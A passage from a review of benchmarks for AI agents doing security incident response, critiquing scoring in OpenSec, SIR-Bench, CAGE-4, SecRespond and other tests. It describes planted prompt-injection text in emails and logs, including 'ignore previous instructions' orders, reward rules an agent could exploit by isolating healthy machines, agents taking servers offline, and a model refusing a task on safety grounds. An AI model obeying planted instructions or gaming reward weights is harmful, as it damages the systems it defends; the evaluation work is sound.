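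The three-agent system scored 0.692 in all 116 trials, which all used the same scenario. This zero variance shows that the system performs consistently on one incident, but not how the quality of its advice would vary across a database failure, a stolen password and a ransomware attack. A program that always printed the same advice to roll back would also have zero variance. Drammeh nevertheless treats the result as a sign that the system is ready for production, and suggests that a company could promise its customers a fixed quality of advice.

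The three agents together got exactly the same score in every trial. This is also surprising for a small model, especially since the single agent's scores varied with the same model and settings. The three agents may have written different advice that fell into the same scoring bands, or the program that combines their answers may have made them more uniform. The published trial outputs should show which. The printed prompts are also a concern because only the risk assessor's mentions version 2.3.0, which a correct answer has to name. The planner still names it in the paper's example, so the printed prompts may be incomplete. If they are accurate, the single agent had to guess the version.

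Drammeh acknowledges that the study used a single scenario and had no human validation, and plans to test at least five kinds of incident and have 10 to 15 practitioners rate 50 trials.

### Containing the right machine and the wrong one

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) scores what an agent does and gives no credit for containment it only writes about. The agent has 15 steps to investigate and contain an attack that continues while it works, and to submit a final report. It can search logs, open emails and read alerts, and it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account.

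The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to exfiltrate it, always in that order. A language model plays the attacker, but the program only lets it choose actions that fit the current stage. Barnes can also store the attacker's moves and replay them, so that two defenders who act alike face the same attack.

Every scenario contains planted instructions, which are text that the attacker has put into emails or logs to mislead the defending agent. Crude ones order the agent to ignore previous instructions, realistic ones resemble normal security material, such as a fake advisory about a harmless domain, and complex ones use several steps or languages. The program counts a violation when the agent uses a tool on a name that appeared only in planted text. In the paper's current version, depending on the model, crude instructions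 led to violations in 0% to 7% of episodes, realistic ones in 15% to 25% and complex ones in 0% to 10%. This count would miss an instruction that leads the agent to leave a compromised machine alone, because the program would have no action to match.

The reward has four parts:

- Attribution: +1 for each fact about the attack that the report gets right, and −0.5 for each it leaves unknown
- Containment: +1 for each correct containment and −0.5 for each false positive containment
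- Safety: −2 for each violation
- Efficiency: −0.1 for each step

According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, the penalty for false positive containment is capped at −1.0 for each type of action. Once an agent has isolated two healthy machines, isolating a third uses a step but adds no further false positive penalty. The scoring also doesn't penalize an agent for letting the attacker continue.

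These rules can give a careful agent and an indiscriminate one the same reward. In this invented example, the correct targets are one machine, one domain and one account. Both agents submit equally good reports and avoid violations.

| | Careful agent | Indiscriminate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent investigating | 9 | 3 |
| Correct containments | 2 (+2.0) | 3 (+3.0) |
| Healthy machines isolated | 0 | 5 (−1.0 after the cap) |
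| Total steps, including the report | 12 (−1.2) | 12 (−1.2) |
| **Reward, not counting attribution** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

A company would much prefer the careful agent, because its staff can still block the last domain by hand, whereas the other agent has cut off five working machines.

Barnes wants the penalty for wrong containment to be large enough to discourage agents from containing everything, but the weights do not achieve this. If an agent thinks a machine has probability *p* of being compromised, isolating it changes the expected reward by *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) − 0.1, which is positive whenever *p* exceeds 40%. An agent that maximised its reward would therefore isolate some machines it thought were probably healthy. Once it reached the cap on false positive penalties, it would isolate any machine it thought had more than a 10% chance of being compromised. Five steps of checking also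 lose as much reward as one false positive containment.

A success rate can be misleading, as the paper's 3 February 2026 version shows. GPT-5.2 contained a correct target in 97% of its 40 episodes, but it also made a false positive containment in 97%. It averaged 1.23 false positives per episode, which lowered its reward by only about 0.6 points, to 3.46. In the current version, its false positive rate is 82.5% and its reward is 3.07, so it matters which version is quoted. The table uses the current version, and its episode counts and fifth column are calculated from that version's percentages.

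| Model | Reward | Episodes with any containment, of 40 | Episodes with a false positive, of 40 | Share of acting episodes with a false positive | Containments after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
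| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a false positive and also the lowest reward. Barnes describes it as partly calibrated, meaning it shows some restraint about when to act. But when it acted, it made a false positive containment about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. Most of its apparent restraint came from the 15 episodes in which it contained nothing. This avoided false positives but was not good judgement, because the attacker got as far as taking data out in all 15.

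The false positive rate counts episodes, so an episode with one wrong block counts the same as one with ten. GPT-5.2's rate of 82.5% therefore doesn't mean that 82.5% of its containments were wrong. For each of the four models, the paper reports fewer than half as many wrong containments as correct ones. An evaluation should publish both the rate and these counts. The sample is also unclear, because the paper lists 20 standard scenarios in its evaluation set but reports results on 40. If each model played the same 20 twice, the results are less certain than if it had played 40 different ones.

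### Checking evidence before acting

The sixth column of the table shows what Barnes calls the evidence-gated action rate, which is the share of containments in which the agent first fetched trusted evidence about the specific target. The measure can expose a lucky guess, because an agent that isolates the right machine without looking at any of its logs gets credit for the containment but not for the evidence.

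*The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* ranks models first by how often they check trusted evidence before a containment, and uses the false positive rate only to break ties. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first when the leaderboard had six models. It checked trusted evidence before 62.6% of its containments, but made a false positive containment in 97.5% of episodes, the worst rate of the six. Claude Sonnet 4.6, added later, checked evidence before 72.2% of its containments and had a false positive rate of 92.5%. Kimi K2.5 checked evidence least often, before 26.7% of its containments, and shared the lowest false positive rate, 45%.

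The measure records whether an agent fetched evidence but not whether that evidence supported the action. An agent can read a log showing that a machine is healthy, isolate the machine anyway and get full credit. A better version would require at least one fetched item that connects the target with the attack. The scenario's author would have to label those items in advance, which is feasible when the logs are synthetic.

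### New evidence or a repeated alert

An agent can also reach the right conclusion by repeating the alert. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "alert parroting". If an alert reports that someone used stolen credentials from an unusual address, an agent can rephrase it, declare an attack and be right. An investigator would also find which other accounts the intruder entered, which files they opened and where they sent the data.

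Begimher and colleagues at Amazon Web Services started with 129 patterns from the company's incident records and replayed them in isolated cloud accounts to produce real activity logs. A language model then wrote variations, which engineers reviewed, bringing the total to 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are harmless events that look suspicious. For each case, engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should find. A finding counts as new if it is not in the alert, is independent evidence for or against an attack, and required the agent to use a tool to discover it.

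The company's own agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the harmless alerts. It reported an average of 5.67 new findings per attack, or 41.9% of those the engineers expected. It used every expected tool in every investigation, which suggests that the number of tool calls would be a poor measure of how well a capable agent investigates.

Several overall figures conflict with the paper's results by type of attack. The right-hand column is calculated from those results and the number of cases of each type.

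| Measure | Published overall figure | Figure implied by the four types |
|---|---|---|
| Share of expected new findings | 41.9% | 33.9% |
| Attacks with at least 3 new findings | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Attacks with at least 5 | 68.4% | 44.8% |
| Attacks with at least 7 | 47.4% | 31.2% |
| Harmless alerts dismissed | 73.4% | 68.6% |

The number of attacks with at least five findings cannot exceed the number with at least three. The overall share of expected findings also equals the share for unauthorised access, the best type, even though the other three types did worse. Until the researchers explain these differences, the results by type are safer to quote. They range from 41.9% of new findings for unauthorised access to 18.0% for malicious files, where the cloud logs don't record what programs do inside a machine.

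Begimher and colleagues combine the detection and dismissal rates with a formula that gives detection nine times the weight. The agent scores 0.942, compared with about 0.86 for human analysts. (The printed formula swaps two terms and would give 0.75, but the reported scores fit the standard version.) The human figure comes from general records of analysts' work under time pressure, not from the same cases. The weighting also penalizes false alarms lightly, so an agent that detected every attack but raised a false alarm on 70% of harmless alerts would still score 0.81.

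The researchers say they chose this weighting because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but causes no direct security harm. This is reasonable for an agent that only writes reports. An agent with OpenSec's tools can take a working server offline when it acts on a false alarm, so the weights would have to change.

### Recovery time and cost

Speed is a natural measure of a response, but researchers can define it in ways that have little to do with clock time. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu divide a response into containment, assessment, preservation of evidence, eviction of the attacker, hardening and restoration. Recovery time is the total duration of the actions that complete all six. In their example, four actions take 1, 120, 25 and 5 minutes, for a recovery time of 151 minutes.

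Their experiment measures time more simply, counting each action as one unit, or two if it includes superfluous steps. The four actions in the example would take four units, and an unnecessary two-hour copy of a hard drive would add no more to the total than an unnecessary one-minute command. The researchers chose this count to avoid assumptions about particular systems. It measures the efficiency of a plan, so "22% shorter recovery times" does not mean that a system would be back online 22% sooner.

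On logs from 25 incidents, Hammar and colleagues' fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters had an average recovery time of 13.46 units. That was 17% shorter than the 16.21 units of the next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 22% shorter than the average for OpenAI's o3. The researchers report failed recoveries separately, at 3% for their method and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without that separate figure, an agent that gave up early on hard incidents might look fast.

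The chart also gives a percentage of ineffective actions, 8.4% for the new method, but these figures may not be percentages. For every model and dataset, the figure is about 5 less than the recovery time, and a typical correct plan has about five actions. If the figures instead count units of recovery time wasted on ineffective actions, even the best method wasted about 60% of its recovery time.

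The money an agent spends is easier to measure. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on Boss of the SOC version 1, a public exercise in which players search a fictional company's logs to answer questions about two attacks. The 31 questions are worth 10,300 points in total, and players lose points for using hints. The researchers added the price of the model's text to the price of the paid tools it used, such as a $1.29 lookup of a domain's ownership history.

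| Model | Score | Cost per 1,000 points | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | $2.98 | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | $3.55 | 1,567 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | $3.52 | 309 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | $6.76 | 1,481 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 73.0% | $5.79 | 4,450 |

The agents that searched most did not score best. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive work depends more on disciplined use of tools than on a larger budget, whereas extra money buys more success in offensive hacking challenges. In their clearest example, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit per question raised its score by only 0.9 points. But the run with the higher limit cost less in total ($39.29 against $43.50), so it barely tested the effect of spending more. GPT-5.5 is an exception to the general pattern, since allowing it more than $0.80 per question added 6.9 points in defence and 2.6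 in offence.

Some models could answer many of the questions without investigating. Given only the text of each question and no tools, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 50.0% and Claude Fable 5 14.6%. The exercise dates from 2017, so some models may have learned the answers in training. Recalling answers makes a model look cost-effective but would not help it in a new incident. Evaluators should therefore publish a no-tools score next to every cost figure.

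The costs also leave out the analyst's time spent checking the work. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $0.31 per attempt at a question. If an analyst paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes checking each answer, each check would cost $10, and the number of wrong or unsupported answers would matter far more than the price of the model.

### Checking a model that acts as judge

Many evaluations use a language model to make judgements that are hard to write as code, such as whether a step was superfluous or whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, for example, adopts the recovery-time count and uses GPT-5.2 to identify superfluous steps. The agent under test also uses GPT-5.2 to revise its guesses about the attacker's tactics, so the same model contributes to the plans and grades them. The paper reports no comparison with human experts. It also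 assigns 20 units to a plan that fails, the same as it assigns to a successful plan made up of ten superfluous actions.

Begimher and colleagues took more care. Their judge's default verdict is that no security activity occurred, and this changes only if the report contains concrete evidence. They also tried using a model to match an agent's findings to the engineers' list, but human annotators often disagreed with it, so the team replaced the model with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text appears in another in the same order. They counted scores above 0.42 as matches. This method agreed with human labels 91.3% of the time.

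That figure applies to the text matching, and the paper gives none for the judge. It is also the highest agreement the researchers found across a range of thresholds, so agreement may be somewhat lower on new reports. Text overlap has the same weakness here as in Drammeh's score, since "The attacker copied no files from the payroll bucket" would easily match "The attacker copied files from the payroll bucket".

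To check a model judge, at least two experts should independently score the same sample of decisions without knowing which agent made them. If the experts often disagree, the evaluator should revise the scoring instructions before any model uses them. The evaluator can then adjust the judge's prompt on half of the sample and measure its agreement with the experts on the other half. A hundred decisions allow only a rough estimate, since 91 agreements out of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 84% to 95%.

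Simple agreement can also flatter a judge. If experts approve 90% of an agent's containments, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches no mistakes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. Both are 90% in this example, so kappa is 0. The engineers who labelled the SIR-Bench cases agreed 94.2% of the time on whether a case was an attack or harmless, with a kappa of 0.87. An evaluator should also report how many harmful actions the judge approved and how many good ones it rejected, because these errors have different consequences.

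Evaluators should also report agreement separately for each agent. A judge that is wrong 9% of the time can still compare two agents fairly if its errors affect both equally. If it gives higher scores to longer reports, or to reports in the style of its own model family, it can make two equally good agents appear different.

Evaluators can also test a model judge with little extra work by planting errors in reports that experts have approved. They replace the compromised machine's name with a healthy one's, reverse a finding or remove the evidence, then check whether the score falls. Scoring some unchanged reports several times shows how much the judge's scores vary when the text stays the same. In a card game, code can score the choices, so a model judge is useful only for assessing the discussion. It can decide, for instance, whether the team chose SIEM Log Analysis because of a clue about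 failed logins or for no stated reason.

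## Testing against logs, compromised machines and live attackers

Card games leave out much of an analyst's work, such as recognising an intrusion in the logs, using tools that may fail and dealing with an attacker who reacts. Researchers have built tests that add these difficulties, from simulated networks to competitions against professional hackers.

### Simulated networks

A network simulator tracks which machines an attacker controls, and the defender issues orders such as restoring one of them. The best-known tests of this kind are the CAGE Challenges, a series of contests from The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership between governments. They use a simulator called CybORG, and most entrants have been agents trained by reinforcement learning.

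The CAGE-2 network has 13 machines. At each of 100 steps, the defender sees alerts and other partial information and chooses one of 145 actions, such as analysing a machine, removing a malicious program or restoring the machine to a clean state. It loses points for compromised machines, especially important ones, and for disrupting services unnecessarily. *Ask the Expert* (Martinez, Satyam and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model on this network only to advise the defender during training. The model occasionally reads a summary of the machines the attacker has just reached and recommends an action for each, and the defender earns a small bonus when its own choice matches. Against an attacker that heads straight for its target, the defender trained with this advice scored −17.9, compared with −21.5 for the same agent trained without it. Against an attacker that sweeps the network, the scores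 were −28.6 and −30.4. A fixed rule also gives a bonus for restoring machines the model doesn't mention, so the model's advice may not explain all of the improvement.

Martinez and colleagues discard the language model after training because they consider it too slow and too risky for live defence. Other researchers have put language models in direct control. Orange's *Supplemental material to the paper From Zero-Shot to Reward-Aware* contains the prompts, code and logs from a comparison of several models with a trained agent. That comparison used *CybORG++* (2024), which includes a debugged version of the CAGE-2 simulator. Scores from the original and corrected simulators may not be comparable, so evaluators should record which one they used.

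In CAGE-4, a team of five defenders each protect part of a network while simulated users try to work, and the team loses points when those users can't reach the services they need. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, gave each language model a plain-language summary of suspicious activity in its part of the network and the outcome of its last action. The agents could analyse machines, place decoys, remove malicious programs, restore machines and block traffic between zones. They could also send one another eight bits of information per step, such as how badly the attacker had compromised their zone.

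A team of five GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 points across several scripted attackers, compared with −493 for a team trained by reinforcement learning. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models did worse than having no defenders. Each setting had only two 500-step episodes, but the gap between the two teams' averages is about four times the standard deviation of the language models' scores, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

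However, the experiment probably understates what GPT-4o-mini could do. The trained agents had practised under the scoring rules, but GPT-4o-mini's prompt deliberately left them out to keep the task realistic. The prompt also warned that restoring machines and blocking traffic disrupt users, and it didn't offer the option of waiting. Castro and colleagues chose a prompt that cast the model as a security expert, although GPT-4o-mini had done worst with that prompt in their trials (−3,810, against −2,888 with plain instructions). Each request contained only the current step, which made it hard for an agent to follow an attack over time. The language model agents also made simple mistakes, such as confusing which colleague had sent a message.

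GPT-4o-mini is also long out of date. As the only language model on a team with four trained agents, the reasoning model o3-mini lost fewer points than GPT-4o-mini did. In a different simulator, the newer open models that Doppalapudi and colleagues tested beat trained agents on a large network.

The GPT-4o-mini team took about 78 minutes per experiment and the trained team took 45 seconds, a ratio of 104 to 1. But five agents make 2,500 decisions in an episode, so GPT-4o-mini took only one or two seconds per decision. That is slow for a simulator, but human responders may need hours during an incident, so the difference in speed matters less than the ratio suggests.

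Smaller differences in CAGE-4 scores may be unreliable. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, re-running the two trained defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. One, KEEP, was the basis for Castro and colleagues' trained team. KEEP's average over 100 episodes had a standard error of about 6 points, and identical copies differed by up to 15 points on the same simulated networks. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. KEEP also lost about six times as many points against an attacker that the researchers had adjusted to do more damage.

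Rice and colleagues also found that if a defender issues an order while its previous action is still running, the simulator ignores the new order without reporting an error. If the ignored order was to restore a machine, the team still loses a point. A defence based on hand-written rules chose the right machine to restore 65.2% of the time, compared with 45.6% for KEEP, but scored 333 points lower than KEEP when it sent orders without waiting for earlier actions to finish. When it waited, the two scores were too close to tell apart.

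Castro and colleagues' agents couldn't wait, so this penalty could have affected them too. It probably explains little of the 2,000-point gap, because o3-mini, the model whose choices the researchers examined in detail, avoided restoring machines.

### Finding an attack in raw logs

The defenders in these simulators work from summaries. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) instead gives its agent a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, with no alert or question to start from. The agent writes database queries and submits the exact time of every event it considers malicious. The records come from published recordings of 106 real attack procedures. A program shifts the dates and disguises the names, which makes the recordings harder to recognise.

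The researchers tested five models on 26 simulated campaigns. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 3.8% of the malicious events, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every tactic (a type of goal an attacker pursues). Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it for none.

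Opus 4.6 found half of the events for five tactics but only 3.8% of events overall, so those five tactics can account for no more than about 8% of the events. Such an uneven distribution is possible because one noisy activity can fill thousands of log lines. The 3.8% score is therefore a poor measure of how much of an attack the model understood. An analyst who identified one event from each stage could reconstruct the intrusion and still score close to zero.

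The answer key comes from Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in a standard format, so a malicious event that matches no rule probably counts as harmless. A conventional program running the same rules would presumably score very well. Finding what the rules miss is a large part of a threat hunter's job, but it can't earn points on this test.

Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives slightly different figures for what appears to be the same test, which it attributes to Simbian. Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the events at an average cost of $17.98 per run, and GPT-5 found 2.24% for $1.07. Some models stopped with queries left because they concluded that they had finished. An investigator searching a log database has no way to tell from the data that the search is complete, whereas the defenders in Backdoors & Breaches always know how many cards are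 still hidden.

Agents do much better when the test tells them what to look for. Kassianik and colleagues' best model scored 93.9% on the questions in Boss of the SOC. The comparison is loose, because the model was the later Claude Opus 4.8 and the exercise had been public for years. But an agent asked which address an attack came from already knows that there was an attack and that the address matters. SIR-Bench gives an intermediate amount of guidance, because each of its cases begins with an alert.

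### Investigating a compromised server

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a copy of a server's whole disk. The researchers set up ten cloud servers, attacked each one over a network and saved a read-only copy of its disk. They chose the cases, which cover Linux and Windows, to resemble patterns in 372 real compromised servers. The agent can read the logs, settings and leftover files through a command line. It also receives a security product's alerts, a list of known weaknesses and a check of the server's settings. In ExCyTIn-Bench, an earlier test that the paper uses for comparison, agents investigate alerts and security logs over several steps but have no disk to examine.

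Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions raised alerts. The rest left changes to files and settings, so an agent that follows only the alerts will miss much of the intrusion.

The agent writes separate reports on the intrusion, the weaknesses and the settings, along with a plan for repairing the server. Security experts divided the expected findings into 280 checkpoints. On each checkpoint, the agent can earn up to three points for detection, which requires finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause. It can earn up to two more for planning a correct and complete fix. Three language models mark the reports independently, and the final mark is the average of their marks. Each pair of models gave the same mark on 72% to 75% of checkpoints. A human expert who marked a sample of 60 checkpoints agreed closely with the models (weighted kappa 0.94).

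The table shows results for six of the 23 models and for a conventional scanner, which searches the disk for known patterns. The detection and planning scores are averages over the servers. The last two columns give detection scores, first for malicious files, processes and network addresses, and then for persistence methods.

| Model | Detection | Planning | Malicious files, processes and addresses | Persistence |
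|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 85.4% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% | 86.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 84.1% | 79.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 84.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 78.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% | 65.2% | 48.7% |
| Conventional scanner | – | – | 43.6% | 2.1% |

No model found every problem and planned a complete repair on any server. The highest detection score on a single server was GPT-5.5's 96.5%, but its planning score there was 33.3%. The highest planning score was 86.0%, by GLM-5.1 on a different server. Wang and colleagues explain that the plans usually began with a correct step, such as deleting a malicious file, and then left out the rest. The plans often omitted replacing stolen passwords, blocking the attacker's outgoing connection or checking that the company's own service still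 worked after the clean-up.

Opus 4.7's first place depends on how the researchers treated a refusal. The model declined every attempt at one of the ten servers on safety grounds, and the researchers averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its average for detection and planning from 72% to 65% and move it from first place to seventh. Leaving the server out is reasonable for measuring skill, but a responder relying on the model would have received no report on that server.

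The evidence that agents search poorly is somewhat indirect. Across all models, detection averaged 75.4% for malicious files, processes and addresses but 58.8% for persistence, which often leaves no running program to raise an alert. The paper also describes individual cases in which agents followed the alerts and never searched the rest of the disk. But some persistence methods did trigger alerts, so comparing these categories doesn't separate problems that raised alerts from those that didn't. Reporting detection rates on that basis would test the claim directly. The scanner's 2.1% shows that the agents add a great deal to at least one existing tool, although the paper does not compare them with human responders.

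The models seem to do poorly partly because they don't know the routine. The researchers wrote general instructions based on the practice of a professional response team, with templates for the reports and plans but no facts about the ten servers. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, and Opus 4.7's overall score for detecting persistence rose from 68% to 88%. Better investigation probably explains much of the detection gain. The templates, which prompt a model to write down steps that earn marks, may explain part of the planning gain. The instructions didn't always help. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 11 and 12 points on two servers, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had worked through the listed steps.

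SecRespond tests investigation thoroughly, but nobody carries out the repair plans, so a command that would have taken a healthy service offline does no damage. The attacker has also already gone.

### Defending a network against another agent

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) have language models attack and defend the same working machines. The attacker is always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender is either another copy of that model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own equipment. Defenders can read logs, change passwords, stop programs, add firewall rules and isolate machines while the attacker looks for another way in.

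The researchers used two kinds of range. The smaller tests, on the MHBench platform, last an hour, and the score is the number of hidden files, or flags, that the attacker captures. The longer exercises use ranges built for professional and military training. In these, the score is the number of machines the attacker controls completely, and the defender gets a 30-minute head start, full documentation and administrator passwords.

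| Range and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, one defended | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines, all defended | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines, one defended | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | 18 to 20 of 30 |
| 30 machines, all defended | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
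| Military exercise | All, after about 48 hours | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

In the run that produced the perfect result on 30 machines, the defenders set the firewalls to reject traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. A company would have lost all its services for as long as those settings remained in place. The score does not measure this loss, but one that included simulated users, like the score in CAGE-4, would have.

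The paper's summary figures also overstate the defenders' success. When the agent defended one database server out of 30 machines, the attacker took 20 flags, as many as with no defender. The results table still lists 33% of captures as prevented by the defence, because it counts the other ten flags, which were in a part of the network that the attacker never reached. The abstract says that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. That range leaves out the tests with a single defended machine, in which the attacker took 60% to 70% of the flags, and the company network with alias2-mini, where it took about 85% of the machines.

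On the company network, Opus 4.6 lost, but the attack took 12 hours instead of 4 and reached fewer machines. Opus 4.6 changed passwords across the network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, whose logs recorded the new passwords. The attacker read them there and took control. The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, but it also left those factory passwords unchanged. After four hours, it changed its own login settings and locked itself out.

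In the military exercise, both defenders kept the attacker out completely. Opus 4.6 detected the attack within 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. But alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network, so its result was mostly due to the strong passwords and other protections already in place.

The comparison with an undefended network is also uneven because the exercises ran for different lengths of time. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take every machine. The two defended exercises lasted 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes. The attacker took only three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted a little over four hours. The alias2-mini result, in which the attacker took no machines, is therefore better compared with those three than with the whole network. Mayoral-Vilches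 and colleagues ended both defended exercises because the attacker had stopped making progress, so extra time might not have changed the outcome. However, they tried each combination of defender and exercise only once.

The attacker was also easier to notice than a careful human would be. Although it was instructed to be stealthy, it set off thousands of alerts, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably inflates the defenders' detection results. In one run, the attacking agent found the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a machine the two agents shared. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Any evaluator running two agents at once should do this from the start.

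### Competing against human attackers

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), teams of US students defend networks of vulnerable machines against live attacks by experienced security professionals. Anthropic, which develops Claude, entered it in two western regional rounds in 2025 and in the national final in April 2026.

| Round | Length | Placing | Differences from the student teams |
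|---|---|---|---|
| Western regional qualifier, February 2025 | 8 hours | 10th of 28 | Claude faced less aggressive attacks |
| Western regional final, March 2025 | 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 | Claude had no physical devices to defend |
| National final, April 2026 | Two days | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents instead of eight students; two attackers of its own |

The accounts of these events give the teams' placings but not their points. In The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, a leader of the attacking team says that a team loses points whenever the attackers get into its machines and steal data. Anthropic also describes how well the teams kept their services running, and writes that attacks in the 2025 rounds affected the students' services more heavily than Claude's. Without a breakdown of the points, outsiders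 cannot tell whether Claude lost points because of break-ins, failed services or something else.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers prepared the tools and split the work among agents with specialised roles, such as strengthening the network or responding to incidents. They told Claude to save a summary of its progress to a file whenever its working memory was nearly full. In the qualifier, they accidentally gave it an outdated version of the tool for running commands, which held it back. At the 2026 final, the agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff.

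A ten-turn tabletop card game is too short to reveal some of Claude's failures, which arise when an agent works for hours and depends on its own summaries. One server in the 2025 rounds displayed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to anyone who logged in. The animation filled Claude's working memory, so the program summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which no longer knew that it was trying to log in. During the qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into philosophical reflection instead of defending the network.

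The three placings don't show a trend, because the opposition changed between rounds, as did the models and tools. Student teams have to qualify for a regional final and win their region to reach the national one. Seventh among regional champions could therefore be a better or worse performance than tenth in an open qualifier.

Finishing seventh out of 11 on one weekend is weak evidence of how good Claude's team is. If it were exactly as good as each student team, and every placing was equally likely, it would finish seventh or lower 45% of the time. A much weaker or stronger team could also finish seventh. The New York Times report concludes that AI systems can't yet match the country's most promising students. Six student teams did finish ahead of the agents, but the agents finished ahead of four others that had won their regions.

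Claude's network and the students' networks also faced different attackers, which makes the comparison harder. Two members of the attacking team, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, dealt only with Claude's network, while their colleagues attacked the students. The pair used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to plan and carry out much of the work, and sometimes left it running unattended. If the seven attackers in The Star's account were the whole team, the other five had ten student networks to attack, so Claude's network had about four times as many attackers as the average student network. But the pair may have been less dangerous than attackers who worked mostly by hand. A fair comparison would require rotating the same attackers among all the teams and publishing the points for each category. It would also require several independent copies of the agent team, because one team's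 result doesn't show how much results would vary.

### What each kind of test includes

Claude Opus 4.6's results varied widely across three of these tests. It found 3.8% of the malicious events in raw logs, earned 78.2% of the detection points on compromised servers, and kept an attacker from capturing anything on a 30-machine network. The tests differ in how much help they give the agent at the start, what they count as success and whether they penalize drastic actions. Barnes's OpenSec does penalize wrong containment, but its logs are synthetic and its attacker must follow fixed stages.

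In the table, an adaptive attacker is one that can change its methods in response to the defence.

| Test | Raw evidence | Working tools | Adaptive attacker | Cost for wrong actions | People to communicate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors & Breaches with agents | No, the referee announces findings | No | No | A wasted turn | None, only other agents |
| CAGE-4 simulator | No, summaries of activity | Simulated actions | No, a scripted attacker | Yes, lost points when users lose service | None, only short messages between agents |
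| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Yes, Windows logs | Database queries | No | No effect on any system | None |
| SecRespond | Yes, a disk and alerts | Command line, for reading only | No | No, nobody carries out the plan | None, only written reports |
| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Yes | Yes | Yes, a language model | Real effects on the machines, but no points lost for cutting off users | None |
| CCDC with Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes, human professionals with AI tools | Real effects on the team's own services | Not described in the accounts of Claude's entries |

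## Judging what a result says about real security operations

A supplier might tell a company that its agents win 70% of their games of Backdoors & Breaches and can therefore run the company's SOC at night. Even if the win rate is accurate, the conclusion depends on several other claims that each need their own evidence.

### Six claims and the evidence for them

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

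| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agents follow the rules | A code referee's check of every turn |
| They choose relevant investigations | Better choices than the random and rule-based players make, on cards the model cannot have memorised |
| One team design beats another | The same deals and dice for every design, a single agent as a control, and enough deals to detect the difference |
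| They can investigate real evidence | Logs or disks from unfamiliar attacks, mixed with harmless activity, and an expert account of what happened |
| They contain attacks without harm | Working machines, an attacker who reacts, and a score that counts lost service |
| They improve an actual security team | A controlled comparison of the team's work with and without the agents |

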